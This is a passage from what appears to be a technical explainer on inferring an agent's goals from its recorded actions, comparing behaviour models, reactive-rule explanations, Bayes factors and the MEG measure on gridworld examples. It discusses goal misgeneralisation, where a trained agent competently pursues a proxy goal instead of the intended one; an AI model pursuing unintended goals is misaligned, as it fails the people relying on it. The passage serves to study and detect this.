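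So the corner explains the trajectory best, and the cheese explains it worse than random choice. Half of the agent's moves were good for reaching the cheese, but random movement would produce the same share in squares where two of the four moves are good. The agent started four steps from the cheese and was still four steps away after eight moves.

The cheese goal scores below chance for two reasons. First, only one of the four actions was good at the first move, and the agent took one of the other three. At the error rate that fits the cheese goal best, 0.5, each of the last seven moves has a probability of 1/4, the same as random choice, but the first move has a probability of only 1/6. This lowers the log-likelihood to −11.50. Second, averaging over error rates lowers it by another 0.90 nats, because the average includes rates close to 0 or 1, which make a trajectory with four good moves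 and four bad ones very improbable.

Orseau and his co-authors saw something similar when they made the triangle move at random for 100 steps. The best-fitting error rate was around 0.6, as one would expect, because a random agent errs half the time where two of the four actions are best and three-quarters of the time where only one is.

A result below chance means that the goal is a misleading guide to what the agent did, not that the agent moved at random. On the grid, the agent's moves clearly weren't random, because the corner goal predicts them well. Other explanations might also predict them well, such as the reactive rule "alternate right and up".

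### Why not assume an error rate?

Using one plausible error rate for every goal would be simpler, but the strength of the result would then depend heavily on that rate. The table gives log-likelihoods for the same eight moves.

| Error rate | Corner | Cheese | Corner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.93 | −24.41 | 19.48 |
| 0.1 | −5.69 | −15.58 | 9.89 |
| 0.5 | −10.40 | −11.50 | 1.10 |
| Best rate for each goal | −4.85 | −11.50 | 6.64 |
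| Average over all rates | −7.05 | −12.40 | 5.35 |

The corner explains the eight moves better than the cheese does at every assumed error rate, but it makes them only three times as probable at a rate of 0.5 and nearly 300 million times as probable at 0.01. The agent is the same in both cases, so an investigator who assumed 0.01 would feel certain after eight moves because of an error rate they had chosen without evidence.

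Assuming an error rate of zero is even worse, because a single error would then rule out a goal completely. Suppose the agent had first bumped into the left-hand edge and then made the same eight moves. With no errors allowed, the corner goal would give this trajectory a probability of zero. Averaging over error rates instead gives the trajectory a log-likelihood of −10.04 under the same goal, which is better than the −12.48 for nine random moves.

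*Fitting* means choosing, separately for each goal, the error rate that makes the observed actions most probable. This removes the arbitrary assumption, but it makes the goals look slightly better than they should because the same actions are used to set the rate and to test the goal. The corner's fitted rate is zero, but it is hard to be confident from eight moves that an agent never errs. *Averaging* is more cautious. If an agent makes no errors over T steps, averaging gives a log-probability ln(T + 1) nats lower than fitting does. The difference is 2.20 nats on the grid and would be only 6.9 nats over 1,000 steps, so the choice matters mainly for short recordings.

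Averaging still assumes that an error rate of 0.9 is as plausible as one of 0.1, but low rates are surely more likely for an agent that did well in training. An investigator could estimate the rate from training levels, where the same actions serve both the intended objective and the proxy goal, and give more weight to rates near that estimate. But the agent may well err more often in an unfamiliar environment, so it would be unwise to rule out higher rates.

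### The Boltzmann model

The error-rate model treats all mistakes alike. With two bad actions available, it gives a step in slightly the wrong direction the same probability as a step off a cliff. The *Boltzmann model* makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Here β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, every action is equally probable, and as β grows, the agent chooses the best action more reliably. Ramachandran and Amir use this rule, but write the parameter as α and describe it as their degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, divides by a parameter λ instead, so a small λ means a reliable agent. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the Boltzmann model, but notes that the same framework can use other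 models of the agent, each with its own likelihood.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse chooses once between left and right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse chooses correctly 80% of the time, the β that fits is ln 2, or about 0.69.

According to Baker and colleagues, a high β fits shortest paths very well and erratic paths very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely. The same is true in the grid. Suppose each move carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches its target, which is the penalty they use for a horizontal or vertical move. Compared with a best move, bumping into the edge wastes one step and moving away from the target wastes two, so these actions are e^β and e^(2β) times less probable. With β = 1, the log-likelihood is −6.52 for the corner and −14.56 for the cheese.

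But if the penalty for each move is 2 and β stays at 1, the results are −5.30 and −21.34. The corner's lead has doubled from about 8 nats to 16, although the optimal behaviour is the same under either penalty. MacDermott and his co-authors regard this dependence on scale as a defect of fixing β. Fitting β removes this dependence, since doubling the rewards halves the fitted β and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

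Fitting also changes the result for the cheese. A Boltzmann agent with β at zero acts uniformly at random, so a goal with a fitted β can never do worse than chance. For the cheese, the best non-negative β is zero, which gives −11.09, the same as random choice. A slightly negative β, which describes an agent that tends to avoid the cheese, would improve this by only about 0.02 nats. The error-rate model put the cheese below chance partly because no single error rate makes the moves uniformly random in every square. So how far a goal falls below chance can depend on the behaviour model, but the cheese goal doesn't help to predict these moves under either model.

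### Soft value iteration

The Boltzmann model is inconsistent because it allows for mistakes on every move but uses values, Q*, calculated as if the agent will act perfectly after the current move. The *soft-optimal* model calculates values that account for randomness in later moves.

The calculation is based on the principle of maximum entropy. Many policies earn the same average reward, and the principle is to assume the most random of them, because any other choice would build in a preference that the goal doesn't explain. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used this principle to assign probabilities to whole sequences of decisions. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) adapted it to environments with chance events by measuring the randomness of each decision given what the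 agent knows when it decides.

*Soft value iteration* calculates the resulting policy by working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step T, the action can no longer affect the reward, so

Q_T(s, a) = R(s)

For each earlier step t, the value is

Q_t(s, a) = R(s) + E[ (1/β) ln Σ_a′ exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ]

and the action probabilities are

π_t(a|s) = exp(β Q_t(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_t(s, a′))

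The expression inside the brackets is a "soft" maximum, which is close to the value of the best next action when β is large and positive. When β is smaller, the other actions also affect it, so a state with several good options is worth more than a state with only one. A square beside a cliff loses value even if a perfect agent could walk past safely, because one of the possible moves is disastrous.

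In an environment with no chance events, soft values make the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to exp(β × total reward), so trajectories with equal total reward are equally probable. The value of each next state raises the probability of one move and lowers the probability of the following move by the same factor, so these values cancel when the move probabilities are multiplied.

This isn't true of the ordinary Boltzmann model. There are 70 shortest routes from (1,1) to (5,5) on the grid. As β becomes very large, the soft-optimal model gives each of them a probability of 1/70, or −4.25 nats. The ordinary model splits the probability evenly between tied moves at each square, so the agent's zigzag gets 1/128, or −4.85 nats, while the route that goes all the way right and then all the way up gets 1/16. The corner goal gives no reason to prefer the route along the edge, so the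 soft-optimal answer is easier to defend. The 0.6-nat difference is small compared with the corner goal's lead over the cheese goal.

MacDermott and his co-authors fit β iteratively for their measure, MEG. They start with some value of β, run soft value iteration, and compare the average reward that the soft-optimal policy earns under the candidate goal with what the real agent earns. If the real agent earns more, they raise β, and if it earns less, they lower it. The log-likelihood has a single peak as β varies, so these adjustments lead towards the best value. For an agent that never errs, β grows without limit, but the log-likelihood converges to a finite number, as it does for the corner goal.

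The error-rate model is more convenient for small grids where mistakes are about equally bad, because it only requires counting good and bad moves. The soft-optimal model is better where some mistakes are much worse than others, as with the chasms in CoinRun, but it needs a full set of values for every β the investigator tries. Both models are guesses about how an agent errs, and a bad guess can make the wrong goal look best. Langosco and colleagues mention a more realistic option, training new agents on the candidate reward and measuring how often they produce the recorded trajectory, but they consider this intractable in practice.

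## Explanations without a goal: random actions and reactive rules

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left square of the 5 by 5 grid, moves right four times and then up four times, and the episode ends when it reaches the top-right corner. These moves have a log-likelihood of −4.97 if the agent's goal is the corner, averaging over error rates as before, and −11.09 if it chooses moves uniformly at random. The goal therefore makes them about 455 times as probable. But the rule "go straight on, and turn left at a wall" produces the same eight moves, so the agent may not be seeking the corner. If the episode had lasted longer, an agent following this rule would have continued along the top edge.

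A *reactive rule* like this one maps what the agent senses to an action without reference to a goal. Such rules can be very simple. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026) compares ways of navigating a 10 by 10 grid, including a wall follower that stores only its heading and a flag for whether it is following a wall.

Random choice is a weak alternative explanation because it predicts any orderly movement badly, even when no goal produces the order. MEG, which measures a goal's advantage over random choice, therefore can't rule out a reactive rule. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure with a similar weakness. It compares the probability that optimising a randomly drawn reward produces a given policy with the probability of drawing that policy at random. In one experiment,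 Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments where the agent could always choose to stay put. They found optimal policies for half of them, gave the other half random policies, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful feature was how often the agent stayed put, which was less often under optimal policies. But an agent that runs in circles never stays put either, so it would look goal-directed by this feature.

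### Weighing goals against rules

Orseau and colleagues directly compare goals with reactive rules as explanations of behaviour. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

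Their method gives each kind of explanation a likelihood. For goals, it is a weighted average, or *mixture*, over the candidates:

M_goal = Σ_u w_u P(actions | goal u)

where w_u is the starting probability of goal u. For the four balloons in their gridworld, each w_u was 1/4 and each P came from the error-rate model.

For reactive rules, which they call devices, it is a mixture of the same form:

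M_rule = Σ_d w_d P(actions | rule d)

A rule could use the agent's last action and the type of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 possible situations. With four actions to choose from in each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

Nobody has to list these rules. Orseau and his co-authors gave each situation its own unknown action probabilities and averaged over all the possibilities. If the agent was in some situation n times and took the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that situation contributes the factor

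3! × n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

and multiplying the factors for all the situations gives M_rule. The formula amounts to learning the rule from the recording. On each visit, it gives an action the probability (k + 1)/(n + 4), where n is now the number of earlier visits to that situation and k is how often the agent took that action there. The first time, every action has a probability of 1/4, as under random choice. If the agent does the same thing every time, the probability of that action rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. A rule therefore scores well when situations recur and the agent responds consistently.

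If goals and rules start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | actions) = M_goal / (M_goal + M_rule)

so only the ratio M_goal / M_rule matters. Statisticians call this ratio a *Bayes factor*. Each nat of difference between the log-likelihoods multiplies it by about 2.7.

Orseau et al. calculated both likelihoods for each of the triangle's routes. The table leaves out a route on which the triangle changes target halfway. Modelling that route requires an extended version of the goal mixture.

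| Trajectory | Log-likelihood under rules | Log-likelihood under goals |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles (25 steps) | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| Taking a slow route to a balloon (66 steps) | −83.5 | −72.0 |
| Following walls | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| Moving at random (100 steps) | −141.6 | −144.1 |

The direct route favours a goal by about 940 to 1, and the circles favour a rule by almost 300 million to 1. Twenty-five random moves would score −34.7, so the four goals predict the circles worse than chance. The wall-following result is just as clear, although the paper's figures for it don't quite agree. The two log-likelihoods differ by 25.5 nats, but the final probability listed for a goal implies a difference of about 17.

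Orseau and his co-authors remark that one might be tempted to say the wall follower "wants to avoid walls". That goal wasn't among the four they tried, and it might have fitted the agent's behaviour better.

The method gives a 92% probability that the random trajectory came from a reactive rule, even though uniform random choice would score −138.6, better than either mixture. The calculation compares only two explanations, so one comes out ahead even when both fit poorly. An investigator can fix this by adding random choice as a third explanation.

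### A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues build their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on this method. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the out-of-distribution test environment,

1. it earns little of the intended reward, and
2. p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories τ.

Here p_agt is the goal mixture and p_dev is the rule mixture. The first condition excludes agents that succeed at the intended task, and the second excludes agents whose behaviour a reactive rule predicts better than a goal does. The definition doesn't specify how much better the goals must predict behaviour than the rules.

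They checked it in the 20 by 20 gridworld where the candidate goals were the true goal and every accessible square. They wrote a procedure for generating each of four kinds of trajectory, all starting from random squares.

- *In-distribution*: the goal is in its usual place, and the agent takes a shortest path there.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: the goal is somewhere random, and the agent takes a shortest path to the usual place.
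- *Capability failure*: the goal is in its usual place, but the agent knows only one memorised path to it. It moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to meet that path, which it then follows to the goal.
- *Robust behaviour*: the goal is somewhere random, and the agent takes a shortest path to it.

| Trajectory | Log-likelihood under goals | Log-likelihood under rules | Probability of a goal |
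|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | −72 | −69 | 0.07 |
| Robust behaviour | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies all four trajectories correctly, but they were scripted rather than produced by a trained network. The goal-seeking ones contained no mistakes and the failing one consisted mostly of random moves, so the check covers only the easiest cases. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the calculation to the hard cases, which are the agents they trained in CoinRun and the mazes.

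The capability failure was also easy to identify because the agent moved at random. Fifty random moves have a log-likelihood of −69.3, so the rules did about as well as chance and were preferred because the goals did worse. A broken agent could instead fail in an orderly way, for instance by walking in circles. The result would then depend on whether any of the rules could describe the circles.

The likelihoods also can't distinguish misgeneralisation from success, so the low reward is needed to detect the failure. In the first two recipes, the agent takes the same kind of path to the same place, and only the position of the true goal differs. (The different scores presumably reflect different path lengths.)

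### A reactive rule in the grid example

The agent in the earlier grid example moved right and up alternately from (1,1) to the corner at (5,5). An agent could do this by following the rule "after right, go up; after up, go right", so the corner goal needs to be a better explanation than rules of this kind.

We can apply the formula from Orseau and colleagues to a rule that uses only the previous action. The agent went up after each of its four right moves. After an up move it went right, which happened three times before the episode ended. The first move has no previous action, so it counts as a separate situation.

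| Last action | Next actions, first trajectory | Factor | Next actions, both trajectories | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right 1 | 1/4 | Right 2 | 1/10 |
| Right | Up 4 | 1/35 | Up 5 | 1/56 |
| Up | Right 3 | 1/20 | Right 3, up 3 | 1/1,680 |
| Product | | 1/2,800 | | 1/940,800 |

Under the rule, the first trajectory has a likelihood of 1/2,800 (log-likelihood −7.94). Its log-likelihood under the corner goal is −7.05, so the moves are only 2.4 times as probable under that goal as under the rule. If the corner and the cheese share the starting probability for goals equally, as in the mixture, the probability that the agent has a goal is just 55%. The case for the corner looked much stronger in the comparison with random choice.

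Now suppose the investigator starts the agent at (4,1), in the bottom row and next to the right-hand edge. It moves right once and then up four times, which takes it to the corner again. All five moves are good ones for the corner goal, and only the first was tied with another. Over the two trajectories, the goal has 13 good moves, eight of them one of two tied moves, so its likelihood is

1/14 × 1/2⁸ = 1/3,584

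with a logarithm of −8.18. The rule's total, from the last column of the table, is −13.75. The corner goal now makes the moves about 260 times as probable as the rule does, and the probability of a goal rises from 55% to 99%.

The two explanations diverge at the third move, when the agent is at (5,2) and has just gone up. In the first trajectory, the agent followed every move up with a move right, so the rule predicts a move right here too, into the edge. The rule gives the actual move, up, a probability of 1/7, which is worse than chance. Under the corner goal, up is the only good move from (5,2), and after ten moves without an error, its probability is 11/12.

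More data from the *same* start would have had the opposite effect. If the agent had repeated its zigzag from (1,1), the totals would have been −12.54 for the corner and −11.84 for the rule. Right and up are equally good for reaching the corner from most squares, so the corner goal can't predict which one the agent will choose, whereas the rule can be fitted to the alternation. A hundred recordings of one route would look like strong evidence for a habit even if the agent would go to the corner from any start.

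The starting point matters because an agent may have only memorised a sequence of actions. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), simple evolved agents with no sensors learned to cross a maze this way, and they failed completely when they started from a slightly different place.

### A policy that followed the wall

Investigators usually can't check their verdict by reading a neural network's rule. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) describes SYMPOL, a method for training agents whose rule can be read. It uses reinforcement learning to train a *decision tree*, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about what the agent senses that ends in an action. The tree itself controls the agent, so anyone who reads it sees the actual policy.

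They trained a tree on DistShift, a small gridworld where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. The goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree consistently solved the level, with an average reward of 0.94 against a neural network's 0.95. Its path led round the lava to the corner, so an observer could easily have concluded that it was seeking the corner, or even the goal.

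The tree had learned neither. According to Marton and colleagues, it kept an empty space on the agent's left, which meant following the wall in that level, and it avoided stepping into lava but had no way of getting around it. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural-network policies got stuck too, but nobody could have predicted this by reading them. After they retrained the tree with the goal and lava placed randomly, it could find the goal.

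Marton and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralisation, as does Marton (2026) in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. Under the definition from Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing some other goal, so this looks like a capability failure in an agent whose training behaviour resembled the pursuit of a goal.

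A likelihood calculation on the training level could easily have led to the same mistake the observer made. The agent that walks round the edge of the 5 by 5 grid reaches the corner after eight moves. If the rules can use the last action and whether there is a wall in front, which is all that "go straight on, and turn left at a wall" requires, the rule mixture scores −8.76 and the corner goal scores −4.97. The corner goal scores higher, even though a rule produced every move, because eight moves are too few for the mixture to learn the rule.

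Changing the starting position doesn't help here, because on an open grid an agent that goes right until it hits a wall and then turns left will reach the top-right corner by a shortest path from anywhere. To tell this rule from a goal of reaching the corner, the investigator would have to let the episode continue after the agent gets there, or put walls inside the grid. A test has to change something that the suspected rule depends on, as Marton and colleagues did when they exposed their tree by changing the layout.

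### Which rules to allow

The result depends on how the investigator sets up the rules, even when the rules have the same inputs. Langosco and colleagues used one error rate for a whole rule instead of separate action probabilities for each situation. Applying a version of this to the grid example, again with rules that use only the last action, changes which explanation wins for the first trajectory.

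| Explanation | First trajectory | Both trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | −7.05 | −8.18 |
| Last-action rules, separate probabilities | −7.94 | −13.75 |
| Last-action rules, one error rate | −6.23 | −14.93 |
| Uniform random choice | −11.09 | −18.02 |

With one error rate, a few consistent moves are enough to suggest that the agent rarely errs anywhere, so the rules' predictions improve faster and fit the first trajectory better than the corner goal does. Once the second trajectory is included, both versions of the rules fit clearly worse than the corner goal. The first trajectory alone was too short to give a result that held under a reasonable change in the assumptions.

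*What the rules can sense* matters even more. Suppose a rule can detect the right-hand edge, and the rule is "go up if the edge is on your right; otherwise go right or up with equal probability". At every square in the two trajectories, this rule gives the same action probabilities as the corner goal. If the investigator writes the rule down in advance and averages over its error rate in the same way, the rule also scores −7.05 and −8.18. More recordings from the lower four rows of the open grid could not distinguish the rule from the goal. Adding a dead end could distinguish them, because an agent seeking the corner would back out of it, while an agent following the rule would stay inside.

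If the investigator doesn't fix the action probabilities in advance, and the rules depend only on whether the edge is on the right, the score for both trajectories is −13.16. This is 5 nats worse than the written rule's score, only because the probabilities must be estimated from 13 moves, while the written rule specifies them from the start. A goal may therefore outscore a rule mixture partly because the investigator specified the goal more exactly.

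A rule based on the agent's exact position would be a lookup table with an entry for each square. It could eventually reproduce any fixed route to the corner, but it would predict the agent's move no better than chance on the first visit to a square. The corner goal predicts the right move even at squares the agent has never visited. The goal's advantage over a lookup table therefore comes from new squares, which is another reason to vary the agent's starting position.

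Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every rule that a computer could carry out, with each extra bit in a rule's description halving its starting probability. One such rule is a program that works out the best route to the corner and takes the next step. It maps inputs to actions, so it counts as a device, and it predicts the agent's behaviour exactly as well as the goal does. Its only disadvantage is a lower starting probability, set by the length of the planning program. However much data the investigator collects, the goal's advantage over the rules can't exceed that fixed difference.

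They suggest limiting this by also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. But this penalty doesn't count the planning in a goal explanation, so it could make almost everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalising complex goals more heavily. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the recordings can't determine how large they should be.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measure only shows how well a particular formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues largely agree, since they call their own probability subjective. That is a fair description of the final probability, but the agent's behaviour can still provide evidence for choosing between a particular goal and a particular rule, because the corner goal and the alternating rule predict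 different moves at (5,2).

How the agent is built helps determine which rules to allow. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and saw one image at a time, so a rule that depends on the last action is a realistic rival only if the image shows that action, for example through the direction the character faces. A network without memory is also itself a reactive rule from images to actions. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is entirely reactive too. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its play well. A reactive mechanism therefore counts against a goal only if someone can state a simple rule that predicts the behaviour as well as the goal does. For the CoinRun agent, the obvious rule to try is one that always moves right.

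Following a rule can also be a way of pursuing a goal. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes blind agents that learned to reach a target location. They spent most of each episode near a wall, even though training rewarded them for arriving quickly and a straighter path would have been faster. The researchers think this is because a blind agent in an unfamiliar building can find obstacles only by bumping into them. When they trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths and didn't follow walls. A wall-following rule would predict many of the blind agents' individual moves, but it doesn't include a target. Moving the target while keeping the building and starting point the same would show how the agents' behaviour depends on the target.

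## Comparing one candidate goal with another

The zigzagging agent's behaviour on the 5 by 5 grid has a log-likelihood of −7.05 if the agent's goal is the corner and −12.40 if it is the cheese, so the corner fits better. How confident an investigator should be in the corner also depends on how plausible each goal was beforehand and how many other goals were on the list. The better-fitting goal may still describe the agent poorly, so it needs a separate check.

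### Bayes factors and odds

The corner goal makes the agent's moves 210 times as probable as the cheese goal does (241,920 / 1,152), so its Bayes factor over the cheese is 210. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule for using it:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the ratio of the two goals' probabilities before anyone looks at the recording, and the posterior odds are the ratio afterwards. If the goals start out equally probable, the posterior odds are 210 to 1 in favour of the corner. If an investigator had initially thought the cheese ten times as likely, the posterior odds would still be 21 to 1 in favour of the corner, a probability of about 95%.

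StatLect's *Jeffreys scale* lists Kass and Raftery's labels for Bayes factors. A factor of 1 to 3 is "barely worth mentioning", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and anything above 150 is very strong. Each factor compares only two explanations and gives no information about a third. On this scale, the evidence for the corner over the cheese is very strong, but the corner's factor over the rules based on the last action is only 2.4, which is barely worth mentioning.

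A Bayes factor can also support the less interesting explanation. Kass and Raftery give the example of the basketball player Larry Bird, whose shooting success varied from 21% to 92% over 44 games. A model in which every shot had the same chance of success fitted these figures fairly well. A Bayes factor can provide evidence for that model, whereas a standard significance test can only fail to reject it, which might just mean there were too few games. Similarly, a recording of an agent's behaviour can be evidence that the agent moved at random.

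With more than one trajectory, the logarithms of the Bayes factors add up:

ln BF(both) = ln BF(first) + ln BF(second, given the first)

The investigator scores the second trajectory given the first because the first is evidence about how often the agent errs. By the start of the second trajectory, from (4,1), the agent has made eight moves without an error under the corner goal, so that goal now gives good moves a fairly high probability. The second trajectory adds 5.68 nats to the corner's lead over the cheese, for a total of 11.03, or odds of about 62,000 to 1. If the investigator had scored it separately, averaging over all error rates afresh, it would have added only 4.38 nats.

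Repeated runs can overstate the evidence for one goal over another. If an agent always chooses the same action in the same state and nothing in the level is random, ten runs from one starting point give ten identical trajectories. Multiplying their Bayes factors would treat one observation as ten, so the investigator should count the trajectory only once.

### The price of an open list

So far the corner has been compared with only one other goal. Now suppose that the investigator had no particular goal in mind and gave each of the 25 squares an equal starting probability of being the target. The corner's contribution to the goal mixture is then its likelihood divided by 25, which lowers its score by ln 25, or 3.22 nats, to −10.27. That is barely above the score for random choice, −11.09, and well below the score for the reactive rules, −7.94.

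The other 24 squares also contribute to the mixture. If the agent wants to reach its target once, and all actions are equally good after that, most of these squares fit badly, but those on the agent's route fit quite well because the agent reached them efficiently too. The square just below the corner, (5,4), has a likelihood of 1/2,048, more than half the corner's. Together the other squares raise the mixture's log-likelihood to −9.32, which is still below that of the rules. The probability that the agent has a goal is then 20%, down from 55% when the corner and the cheese were the only candidates. If it has one, there is only a 39% chance that it is the corner.

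After the second trajectory, the corner's contribution is −11.40 and the whole mixture scores −11.27, so the other squares now add little. The rules score −13.75. The probability of a goal rises to 92%, and the corner accounts for 87% of that. Nearly all the rest is for (5,4), which the agent passed through both times. Starting the agent at the left-hand end of the top row would help to distinguish the corner from (5,4), because an agent heading for (5,4) could move down as well as right.

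The agent and the corner goal's fit to its moves are unchanged, but the investigator must apply a penalty for having considered 25 possibilities. This penalty is fixed, while the evidence grows with each informative trajectory. In the 20 by 20 gridworld that Langosco and colleagues used, equal starting probabilities penalise each candidate by at most ln 401, or about 6 nats. Their misgeneralising trajectories still scored about 16 nats better under goals than under rules.

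### Giving some goals a head start

Equal starting probabilities are simple, but they treat "reach the corner" as no more plausible than "reach the square two along and three up". Orseau and colleagues also consider giving each goal a weight of

w = 2^(−ℓ)

where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so each extra bit costs 0.69 nats.

Suppose the description of a target square on the grid begins with one bit for whether the square is a corner. Two more bits identify which corner, so each corner gets a weight of 1/8. Each of the other 21 squares gets 1/42. The top-right corner's description length falls from 3.22 nats to 2.08, and the corner's contribution on the first trajectory rises from −10.27 to −9.13.

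A weighting like this can affect the odds more than the data do. On the first trajectory, the corner's Bayes factor over (5,4) is 1.8. The weights multiply it by 5.25, giving odds of 9 to 1, and most of that lead comes from the corner having a short description in the investigator's language. After both trajectories the Bayes factor is 6.9, so the recordings themselves now favour the corner more clearly.

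Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define. Kass and Raftery recommend checking how far a conclusion depends on the priors. For a short list of goals this takes minutes, because only the prior weights change and the likelihoods stay the same. If the corner is the most probable goal under equal weights, under weights that favour short descriptions and under weights that favour the intended objective, the choice of prior hardly matters. If it is the most probable under only one of them, the investigator needs more trajectories.

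### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) avoids starting probabilities by comparing each goal with random choice. MacDermott and colleagues define it, for an agent with policy π and a candidate reward R, as

MEG = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t|s_t) − ln(1/A) ) ]

Here A is the number of actions, and π_β is the soft-optimal policy for R, computed by soft value iteration. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts an action, and the second measures how well random choice predicts it. The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and E_π averages over the episodes that the agent produces. With recordings, the investigator averages over the recorded trajectories instead. The rationality parameter β is set to the value that gives the best predictions.

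For the mouse that chooses once and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β gives the correct choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of the mouse's choice is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random choice scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. MEG lies between zero and ln A for each decision, where A is the number of available actions, so longer episodes allow higher values.

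For the same agent and episodes, the difference between two goals' MEG scores is a log Bayes factor, except that it uses fitted values of β instead of averaging over β. But MEG is an average per episode, so it doesn't grow as recordings accumulate. It measures how closely the behaviour follows a goal, whereas a Bayes factor measures how sure the investigator can be. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 however long anyone watches it, but after 100 choices there is overwhelming evidence, roughly 19 nats, that it isn't choosing at random.

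If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG of any reward in some class, such as all rewards that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese. With a fitted β, rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG, so this class contains only three distinct goals: getting the cheese, avoiding it and not caring. The rewards that a neural network can represent form a much larger class. Unlike the mixture over 25 squares, taking the maximum doesn't penalise larger classes. Adding more rewards can raise the score but never lower it, so scores for known and unknown goals aren't directly comparable as evidence.

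### Easy goals and narrow goals

MEG gives low scores to goals that are easy to achieve. If nothing in the environment is random, the goal is all-or-nothing, and the agent always achieves it, then MEG is −ln f, where f is the probability that an agent moving at random would achieve the goal. An agent making eight random moves from (1,1) has a 90% chance of leaving the bottom row at some point, so the goal of leaving that row scores 0.11 nats for the zigzagging agent. Only 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves reach the corner, so the goal of reaching the corner scores 6.84 nats.

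MacDermott and colleagues' CliffWorld scores show the same effect. The agent earned 10 points in a goal square, lost 10 in a cliff square and lost 1 everywhere else. For each goal size, the table gives the optimal policy's MEG for the true reward and for the reward that a neural network fitted.

| Goal squares | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
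| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true reward's score roughly halves as the goal gets wider, although it rises slightly at the last step, which MacDermott and colleagues don't explain. The fitted reward's score stays high because the network can reward the nearest goal squares and not the others. With one goal square, the fitted reward scores lower than the true one. Since the network should be able to represent the true reward, this suggests that the search didn't find the highest-scoring reward.

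A second experiment shows how much the behaviour model matters. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that were optimal except for a share of random moves. With 10% random moves, the true reward's score dropped from 37.8 to 2.4, even though the agent still acted on that reward nine times out of ten. The fitted reward scored 26.1. With 50% random moves, the true reward scored 0.20 and the fitted reward 2.9. The true reward probably scored so low because the soft-optimal model assigns a low probability to costly mistakes, while these policies moved at random beside the cliff as often as anywhere else. The model can account for those moves only with a low β, which makes all its predictions vague. The error-rate model would have suited these policies better. If a plausible goal has a low MEG, an investigator should therefore try another behaviour model before rejecting the goal.

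A preference for narrow goals can favour goals that are too specific. "Reach the corner by going right and up alternately" is narrower than "reach the corner", and it scores 11.09 for the zigzagging agent, the highest score possible. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this objection more generally, asking how a measure could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. A single recording often can't distinguish two such goals, but the narrower one implies extra predictions, which can fail in a new level. The alternating version already fails on the second trajectory, where the agent goes up four times in a row.

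### Seeking and avoiding

A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19, because MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative. The model then gives the highest probability to the actions that lead to the least reward. They argue that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance on a goal is an accident, and that consistently missing the cheese is no accident either. For anyone who wants to distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, they suggest making the score negative when the agent earns less reward than it would by choosing at random.

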